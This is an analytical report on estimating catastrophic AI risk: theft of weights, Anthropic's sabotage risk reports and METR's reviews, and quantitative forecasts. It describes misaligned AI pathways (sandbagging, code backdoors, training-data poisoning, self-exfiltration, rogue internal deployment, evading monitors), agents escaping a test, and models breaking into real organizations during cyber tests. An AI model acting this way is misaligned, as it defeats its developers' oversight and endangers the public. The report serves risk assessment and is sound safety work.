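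The stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the model the developer tested. A thief can train away its refusals, as people already do with open-weight models. Anthropic removed some material from its training data to make its models less dangerous, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. The best model to steal may be one the developer hasn't released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff heavily use a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

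### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
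| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which the top countries can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for that level, appeared in 2026.

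The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND does not assign a probability of theft to any level, so a developer that meets SL3 still has to estimate how often stronger attackers will try and how often they will succeed.

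### Anthropic's February wording

Anthropic wrote that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its stronger models, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". It considers an insider sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. This protection is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale against outsiders, but below SL3 against insiders.

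The abilities of "most attackers" are also a poor guide to the chance of theft. If only ten groups out of 1,000 can steal the weights, the chance depends almost entirely on those ten.

In rating chemical and biological risk, Anthropic considers two ways an attacker could use stolen weights. The attacker could steal them for private use, which the company thinks would be very challenging for most attackers. The attacker could also use a version without safeguards that someone else had stolen and made fairly widely available. Anthropic calls this also unlikely, because the thief would also have to distribute the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. It redacted part of its reasoning here. It gives neither route a probability, and rates the whole category "very low but not negligible".

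Anthropic's rating covers individuals and small groups with modest resources. They can't mount a state-level operation, so excluding states makes sense if these attackers must steal the weights themselves. But the exclusion fails if someone else steals the weights and passes them on. A state-backed group or an employee, both of which the security analysis leaves out, could take the weights, and a novice covered by the rating could later download them. To keep the rating low, Anthropic has to argue not that theft is hard but that such thieves wouldn't try, wouldn't share the model or couldn't share it for long, which may be right.

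The exclusion matters more for novel weapons, where the attackers are well resourced. In February, Anthropic advised the industry that a model able to significantly help such attackers would probably need security at around SL4, and judged that its own models were below that threshold. It has since reworded the threshold and said that its models may meet the original version. If they do, they would probably have needed protection under the February advice from theft by the state-backed attackers whom Anthropic had put out of scope.

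Those exclusions may be out of date. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the appendix on weight security among the parts of the newer report that changed because of AI's hacking ability. That ability also makes it harder to separate the attackers Anthropic covers from those it excludes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that AI has collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, "most attackers" may soon include many who can do what only states could do before.

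### How other developers treat theft

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. All of them cover the security of model weights except the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Cohere's and NVIDIA's are among those eleven, but METR found no capability thresholds in them to show when security has to get stronger.

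OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" for a model at its High level even during development. This timing is sensible because weights can be stolen before a model is released. But readers can't tell from the word "appropriate" which thieves the controls should stop, whereas Anthropic at least names the ones it excludes.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. For risk treatment, which includes measures against theft, the median was 21%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a limit a company can't show that the remaining chance of theft is small enough. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to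 promise future protections instead of specifying them in advance. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company with excellent security but a vague document would score badly.

### How a yearly chance adds up

Suppose a developer has a 3% chance of losing its weights each year (all the numbers in this example are invented). If the chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is

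1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%.

Even a well-defended developer could face about a 3% chance of having its weights stolen each year, if attackers made ten attempts a year and each had a 0.3% chance of success. If five developers had similar models and each independently faced the same annual risk, the chance that at least one would lose its weights within five years would be 53%.

A stolen copy also stays dangerous after the year of the theft. Let the yearly risk of catastrophe be 1 in 100,000 from the model behind its safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 while a thief has a dangerous copy. Over five years, the model behind safeguards contributes 5 in 100,000. Assuming that any theft happens at the start of a year, stolen copies add the following (all figures invented):

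| Stolen weights stay dangerous for | Chance that a thief has a dangerous copy in year five | Added over five years, per 100,000 | Total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 15 | 20 |
| 3 years | 9% | 35 | 40 |
| 5 years | 14% | 43 | 48 |

An estimate that assumes no theft would give 5 in 100,000, which is four to ten times too low. Even the totals in the table can omit some risk, because weights stolen in year five may stay dangerous after the five-year period ends.

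The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of theft. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 3%, the three-year case would add only about 1 in 100,000, and leaving theft out would matter little. Anthropic gives no figure for this chance, so a reader can't tell which of the two percentages is closer to the truth.

### What makes a theft less dangerous

The 1 in 1,000 figure in the example assumes that a stolen copy reaches someone who would misuse it. A state that steals a model for its own research has good reason to keep it secret, because sharing it would give away the advantage and might expose the theft. Selling public access probably wouldn't be profitable. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country like Russia doesn't have enough chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If only one theft in ten put the model in dangerous hands, theft would add 3.5 in 100,000 in the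 three-year case instead of 35. The total would then be 8.5 in 100,000, still well above 5.

Keeping a stolen model secret doesn't reduce the risk if the thief is the one who would misuse it. A state with a secret weapons program, for example, could use the model without showing it to anyone.

Hardware is another obstacle. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The memory requirement would stop many individuals but hardly any states. Individuals could also get around it if someone else ran the model for them, and this may not cost much. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the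 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in some of its hacking tests would cost less than $500.

Theft also matters less if anyone can download an equally capable model. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four to twelve months. A stolen model may therefore add little marginal risk after about a year, so the one-year row of the table is the most relevant to marginal risk. Absolute risk doesn't fall in the same way, and a thief who can steal each new model doesn't have to rely on an old one.

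### The record of known thefts

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a developer that keeps its frontier models closed. The nearest cases are leaks. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Thieves have taken other secrets from AI companies. Toner describes a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, in which the attacker learned how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. A few months later, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies.

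Other developers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that US agencies named six Chinese companies doing this on a large scale. Toner points out that distillation can't reproduce a whole model. Know-how can also leak, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation is sometimes enough. A bound on weight theft doesn't cover distillation or leaked know-how, though either could help someone build a capable model without the original's safeguards.

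The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that capable attackers haven't stolen any. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by advanced groups often go undetected for years. Developers can also be slow to notice problems in their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI took twelve days to suspect that its own agents had escaped from a test.

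Suppose, for illustration, that three developers have had weights worth stealing for three years, and that one theft in five becomes public. Even if every developer lost its weights every year, there would be a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that none of the nine thefts became public. An absence of reported thefts would therefore not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a theft every year at every developer.

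The record is better evidence against thefts that end in wide release than against thefts kept secret. People would probably notice a leaked frontier model quickly, as they did with Meta's, so it is unlikely that anyone has stolen one and released it widely. But a state could have stolen a model's weights and kept them secret without leaving any public sign.

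## Anthropic's reports on autonomous AI risk and METR's reviews

A model could also help cause a catastrophe that no one intended. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code, generate training data and run experiments. If Claude were misaligned, meaning it acted on aims its developers did not intend and would reject, it could do damage through this work, for instance by skewing the results of safety research.

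The harm from such sabotage is mostly indirect. In February 2026, Anthropic focused on sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If the catastrophe had a hypothetical probability of 2%, such sabotage would raise it to at least 3%. A rating of sabotage risk therefore covers only the risk that present models might add and does not bound the original 2%.

### Which models a conclusion covers

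In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Anthropic argued that it also applied to future models within a specified scope.

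With a clause like this, a company doesn't have to write a full report for every release. But the report's conclusion applies to a new model only if every premise behind it still holds. An argument about sabotage depends on what the model can do, how the developer trained it, what access it has and how closely people monitor it. Giving the same model more access could therefore invalidate the conclusion as easily as replacing the model with a more capable one.

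Anthropic's later reports have also relied on resemblance between models. The company's earlier models showed no sign of dangerous goals in heavy use, and it trained each new one in a broadly similar way. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. Small jumps can also add up. If each model has a 98% chance (again an invented figure) of resembling the last one in the ways that matter, the chance that the resemblance holds through ten releases is only 82%.

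Such a conclusion can go out of date quickly. The February Risk Report focused on Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. In a reply that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the company first had "Mythos-class models" that same month. The report's main analysis therefore described Anthropic's strongest model for less than a month.

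The August report covers the period to July 15 and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic carried out a much shorter review before expanding internal use of Model 2. thezvi notes that the evidence for such a review comes mostly or entirely from versions of the model saved earlier in training. This is hard to avoid, because the best evidence about how a model behaves in real work comes from deploying it.

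Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this kind of risk is hard to bound confidently even over months. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test.

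### The eight pathways

In both February and August, Anthropic listed the same eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. It holds back effort on safety research in general, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train future models.
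5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates on its own.
6. It keeps an unauthorized copy running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

In April, Anthropic used only the first six pathways. Mythos Preview was available to only a small set of outside customers, and the company thought this reduced the risk from external use enough to leave it out. But the last two pathways depend more on who the customers are than on how many there are, because one AI developer or government department could be enough.

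Three days after publication, Anthropic also narrowed some of its wording to clarify that certain passages were about alignment failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". Readers of the first version could have taken those passages as a much broader reassurance.

### How Anthropic divided the risk in August

The August analysis is more formal. Anthropic defines the total risk R as the expected catastrophic harm from a model's misaligned computations, after subtracting what safeguards prevent. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has published for Claude, and if it could affect what the model does. The total then has three parts:

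R = R(covered) + R(other) + R(engineered).

R(covered) is the risk from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. R(other) is the risk from natural misalignment that causes harm in some other way, and R(engineered) is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI model introduced deliberately. The last two are residual terms, like the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactors.

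Anthropic splits the covered part again. "Known" misalignment is the kind it has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is

(probability that it occurs) × (harm if it occurs) × (fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent).

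Anthropic supports its estimates of these factors with numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

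thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition, so the dispute is about the entries. In the middle row, nearly all the reassurance comes from the first factor. For example, if "very low" means 1 in 1,000 and safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm (both invented figures), the low probability reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000 and the safeguards reduce it by a factor of only 2.5.

Each factor also has to be conditional on the ones before it. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, the company's detection methods would already have failed, so they would be less likely to catch the harmful act. thezvi rejects Claim 6 for this reason. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case, so they may not disagree by much.

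Claim 5 depends partly on Anthropic's expectation that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that some of them would happen where the company was watching, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being noticed, staff would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. But a model that could tell where nobody was watching might make all its attempts there. This argument is also weaker when one success can't be undone, as when a model copies itself to outside computers, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harms.

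### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic treats R(other) as low because, it says in Claim 7, its "threat modeling is sufficient". It says that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that these eight pathways covered the possibilities they could think of. For each pathway, they argued either that it was unlikely or that the company would detect or contain it before it caused catastrophic harm.

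That is reasonable evidence that R(covered) is low, but much weaker evidence about R(other). In April, Anthropic had called its shorter list "sufficiently representative" of the risks it meant to cover. thezvi objects that success against listed threats would be informative about unlisted ones only if the listed threats were a "held out test set", meaning cases the safeguards' designers had not prepared for. Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight threats in mind, so success against them may not carry over to others.

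The closest thing to a check of the list of risk pathways against an unforeseen case came in the summer of 2026, when models broke into real organizations during cybersecurity tests. No pathway on the list describes a model attacking an unrelated company to get a better test result, although the fifth, autonomous operation, is fairly close. thezvi adds that the events at OpenAI accidentally corrupted part of its training process, which could be as damaging as deliberate sabotage of safety research.

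These incidents show that capable models can do serious unauthorized things that don't fit neatly into the categories their developers were watching. Anthropic could fairly reply that Claim 7 is about catastrophes, that none of the incidents was one, and that the list was never meant to include every kind of misbehavior.

A second team could test the list by drawing up its own without seeing the first. If both teams listed eight pathways and six were the same, a standard method for estimating animal populations would put the total at about 8 × 8 / 6, or roughly 11. Together the teams would have found ten, so about one would still be missing. The method assumes the teams think independently, but AI safety researchers tend to read the same papers, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The method also counts pathways without measuring how dangerous they are.

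Claim 8 concerns engineered misalignment, a risk Anthropic considers low because inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be difficult and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi responds to the second point that someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and get a far worse result than they intended. Company insiders may be best placed to tamper with a model, and Anthropic's February analysis of weight security excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope.

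### If models could hide what they do

Many of the other claims depend on Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately get around its methods for monitoring and correcting models. Its evidence is that current models are bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, at keeping secrets, and at choosing when to misbehave without giving themselves away.

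This matters because much of the evidence for alignment consists of not having seen certain kinds of misbehavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous form of misalignment. If a misaligned model would show signs of it 95% of the time, then seeing no signs reduces the probability to about 0.3%. If the model can hide its misalignment and would show signs only 10% of the time, seeing none reduces the probability only to 4.5%.

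Now suppose Anthropic is 90% sure of Claim 1, that its models can't hide misalignment. If it sees no signs of misalignment, the probability of misalignment is about 0.7%, and two-thirds of that comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is wrong. More observations of the same kind would barely reduce this part. Anthropic itself says that if Claim 1 is false, many of its other claims fail too, so counting them as separate layers of protection would repeat the mistake of treating neighboring control rods as independent.

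thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. The evidence also comes largely from tests, and a model with strong covert abilities might recognize a test and hide them. Anthropic lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that a model's abilities or inclinations could change suddenly as models grow.

An incident can go unnoticed even when the model hides nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the last of its four test incidents only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible" a month later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious. The models had concealed nothing, so the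 delay happened because nobody had looked in the right place. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use is extensive but also has gaps.

### Honest mistakes

The February and August ratings measure slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included cases where a model "inadvertently" alters the results of safety research, and Anthropic listed "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as a possible cause. By April, Anthropic had excluded both "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and honest mistakes were still outside the threat model in August.

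The April scope still included accidental harm from a misaligned act. It would cover damage a model caused by bypassing a restriction to finish a task, but not the same damage caused by a coding error the model made while following all its instructions.

Mistakes are missing from the August residual terms as well, since all three parts of R cover only harm from misaligned computations. Even if Anthropic had found every pathway from misalignment to catastrophe, it would still have no estimate of the risk from mistakes. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has pointed out that mistakes can lead to misalignment. An aligned model might be careless when it trains a new model or starts a group of helper agents, and the result might be misaligned. thezvi thinks the threat model should include incidental harm of this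 sort.

One argument for the narrower scope is that developers can catch many honest mistakes with ordinary testing and review, whereas a misaligned model might try to get past those checks. Covering mistakes and misalignment in one argument could also make both harder to assess. Anthropic had spent most of its February analysis on whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, and much less on mistakes, so the new wording may partly have brought the stated scope into line with the analysis. But under the narrower scope, mistakes that could contribute to a catastrophe need a separate estimate, especially as people leave models to do more work unchecked.

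### From "very low" to "low"

These are the four main assessments:

| Assessment | Main models | Stated scope | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Misaligned autonomous actions; some future models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Eight pathways; innocent mistakes included | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Six pathways; honest mistakes and misuse excluded | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
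| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Eight pathways and two residual terms; honest mistakes excluded | Low |

In April, Anthropic said the risk had risen but kept the label. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

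In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents and said its uncertainty had grown, but its arguments probably still supported "very low". The August rating is higher than the February one even though it leaves out honest mistakes. If both ratings were right when Anthropic made them, the risk from misalignment alone rose at least as much as the labels suggest.

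thezvi points out a problem with saying that "very low" might still be justified. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. By Anthropic's own formula, the overall rating had to be at least "low", even if the eight pathways contributed nothing. thezvi would lean toward "medium".

Anthropic was probably right to let the incidents affect its rating even though they didn't fit its pathways well. The incidents were evidence that it understood its models less well than it had thought. The formula has no separate term for that, so the company had to adjust the rating by judgment.

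### METR's October review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the August report for METR, and their best guess was that the risk as of July was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

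That last doubt is serious for anyone who wants an upper bound. If a company's methods would lead it to rate the risk "low" whether it was low or high, that rating is hardly evidence that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues could still agree with the rating because they had another reason to believe it.

But limited ability supports the rating less as models become more capable. Limited ability makes a model less likely to hide its aims, less able to carry out a long plan and easier to stop. A more capable model might weaken all three protections at once, and the rating would then have to rest on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found less convincing. A bound that relies on limited ability should therefore specify the capability level at which it stops applying.

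METR's review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the deeper access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public report. Outside readers of the August report may therefore have been too reassured.

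### Research that AI speeds up without taking over

Anthropic assesses automated research separately. A rapid speedup in research could upset the balance of power between countries, and if AI speeds up AI research, it could bring many other dangers sooner. In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" and said Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research in key fields.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, objected that this overlooked how much research could speed up well before full automation. If AI did half of the work in almost no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go about ten times as fast. Real speedups would be smaller, because experiments still need computing time and people have to check the results, but being far from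 full automation doesn't rule out a large speedup. METR also noted that the February claims did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced by then.

In August, Anthropic used a threshold that covers partial automation. Under this threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by automation is a possible early warning of a much larger danger, an effective scaleup of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. Anthropic believed that its research was speeding up but that the pace had not yet doubled.

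METR then sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

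Whether they had depends on how much of the speedup came from AI. If progress became twice as fast and AI accounted for 60% of the increase (an invented share), AI alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If progress became three times as fast, AI with the same share would have made it 2.2 times as fast. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary, and that although AI was speeding up the company's research, it was hard to say exactly how much.

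Faster progress also shortens the time for which limited ability can support the misalignment rating.

### What METR's own report left out

METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examining the AI agents that each company used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR assessed whether these agents might start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without their developer's permission or control. In a post that appears in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR describes the focus as agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company" and organizes the findings around the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

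Assessing companies instead of named models avoids one problem with the October 2025 pilot, because the assessment can include an unreleased model without a separate argument that it resembles an older one. But METR explicitly excluded the "indirect undermining of human control". That could include agents that gradually bias the research people rely on, or take over decisions until nobody can overrule them.

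METR's subject, rogue deployment, is closest to Anthropic's fifth and sixth pathways. Sandbagging and the poisoning of training data are less directly related to it, and METR's study of internal use excludes outside customers. A reassuring result on rogue deployment would therefore support only part of Anthropic's overall rating. It would provide even less evidence about the scenario Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which humans slowly lose influence over institutions, possibly without any agent intending harm.

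## Quantitative models and forecasts of AI risk

Most of the AI assessments described so far conclude with a word such as "low". Some researchers instead ask forecasters for a yearly figure or calculate one, much as reactor analysts did from records of pump failures. With a number, readers can more easily dispute the estimate and see which parts of it depend on how people will use the model.

### From test scores to yearly losses

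Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to the most capable states' spies. Each model multiplies four inputs:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

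The team estimated each attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of 14 attacker goals, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They then multiplied the steps' conditional probabilities, as in a reactor event tree.

The team first estimated the inputs for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, mostly from data covering the previous two or three years. To link AI test scores to each input, they ranked tasks by difficulty in two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and estimated again. Finally, the team used a computer to repeatedly draw random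 values from the experts' ranges and multiply them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the same steps for AI risks in general.

Here is a small version with invented numbers, for criminal groups that attack small companies with ransomware:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Deployment assumption behind the "with AI" figure |
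|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 | Every group has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | Full access, so no provider blocks accounts |
| Chance of success at each of four steps | 50% | 60% | Full access, and defenses no better than before |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | Full access, and victims no better prepared |

The expected loss is $12.5 million a year without AI and about $43 million with it. That is 3.4 times as much, although no single input rose by more than 25%.

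Murray and colleagues assume full access, reasoning that attackers can get around a closed model's safeguards or modify an open-weight model. If only one group in five managed this, the loss in the example would be about $19 million. The assumption makes the estimate too high wherever safeguards work, which is the right direction of error for an upper bound.

Other choices probably make the estimates too low. The benchmark score counts only what an AI can solve in a single attempt, while an attacker can often try again. The team left out hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because they generally can't do it, but one fear about AI is that it will give amateurs that ability. The team also counted harm only in dollars, although they note that an attack on infrastructure could kill people. The results therefore don't bound the risk of a cyber catastrophe, and the team advises against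 using the exact numbers for decisions.

Asking human experts was slow, because the scenario of ransomware against small companies alone needed 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

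In two scenarios, AI as good as the best available in late 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the team calculated the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the damage without AI is most likely $1 million but could range from zero to $20 million, the average is $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $1.2 million with AI but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million, the average drops to about $1.3 million. This is a serious flaw for catastrophic risk, because much of the expected harm comes from the top of the range.

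*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, uses a simpler model based on historical cases and expert judgment. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The study's web abstract gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, so the two versions differ less in the multiplier than in the level of risk.

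The deployment assumption in this model is easy to miss because it is part of the starting condition. An AI makes more graduates capable only if they can get dangerous answers out of it. Someone who knows that an AI could teach these skills still needs to know how many people can use it without safeguards before applying the 1.0%.

### Forecasts under stated conditions

Researchers can also ask forecasters directly for the yearly risk. In principle, a forecaster's answer covers every pathway to the outcome, because the forecaster doesn't have to list the pathways.

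The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, took this approach in a study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

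| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA customers and orders | 0.4% |

The measures in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the increase caused by the ability to make influenza. One of them, DNA screening, would also hinder someone who used a stolen model or none at all. If screening helps at all, then how developers deploy their models accounts for only part of the gap between 1.25% and 0.4%, and nobody reported how large that part is.

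The 0.4% in the last row is also a conditional estimate, because it assumes that the measures are in place. If there were only a 50% chance of that (an invented figure), the risk given this AI ability would be about 0.8%.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, before the study came out. Anyone who took the conditional forecast literally would then have raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when FRI later surveyed a different panel of 77 people, their median for a slightly broader event was again 0.3%. The new panel may have disagreed with the old one or not known about o3's result. People may also decide, when an AI passes a test years early, that the test meant less than they had thought. A conditional forecast made before the event can't show whether it is right to raise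 the risk estimate or to discount the test.

The second panel also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks and the median generalist forecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%, so specialist knowledge of the laboratory didn't improve the forecasts, although the groups were small. Forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress on the virology test but overestimated novices' success in the laboratory, and no single correction would have fixed both errors.

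After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The middle half of the first survey's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and the range was notably narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues interpret the narrowing as growing consensus. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts, which can make estimates converge whether or not they are accurate.

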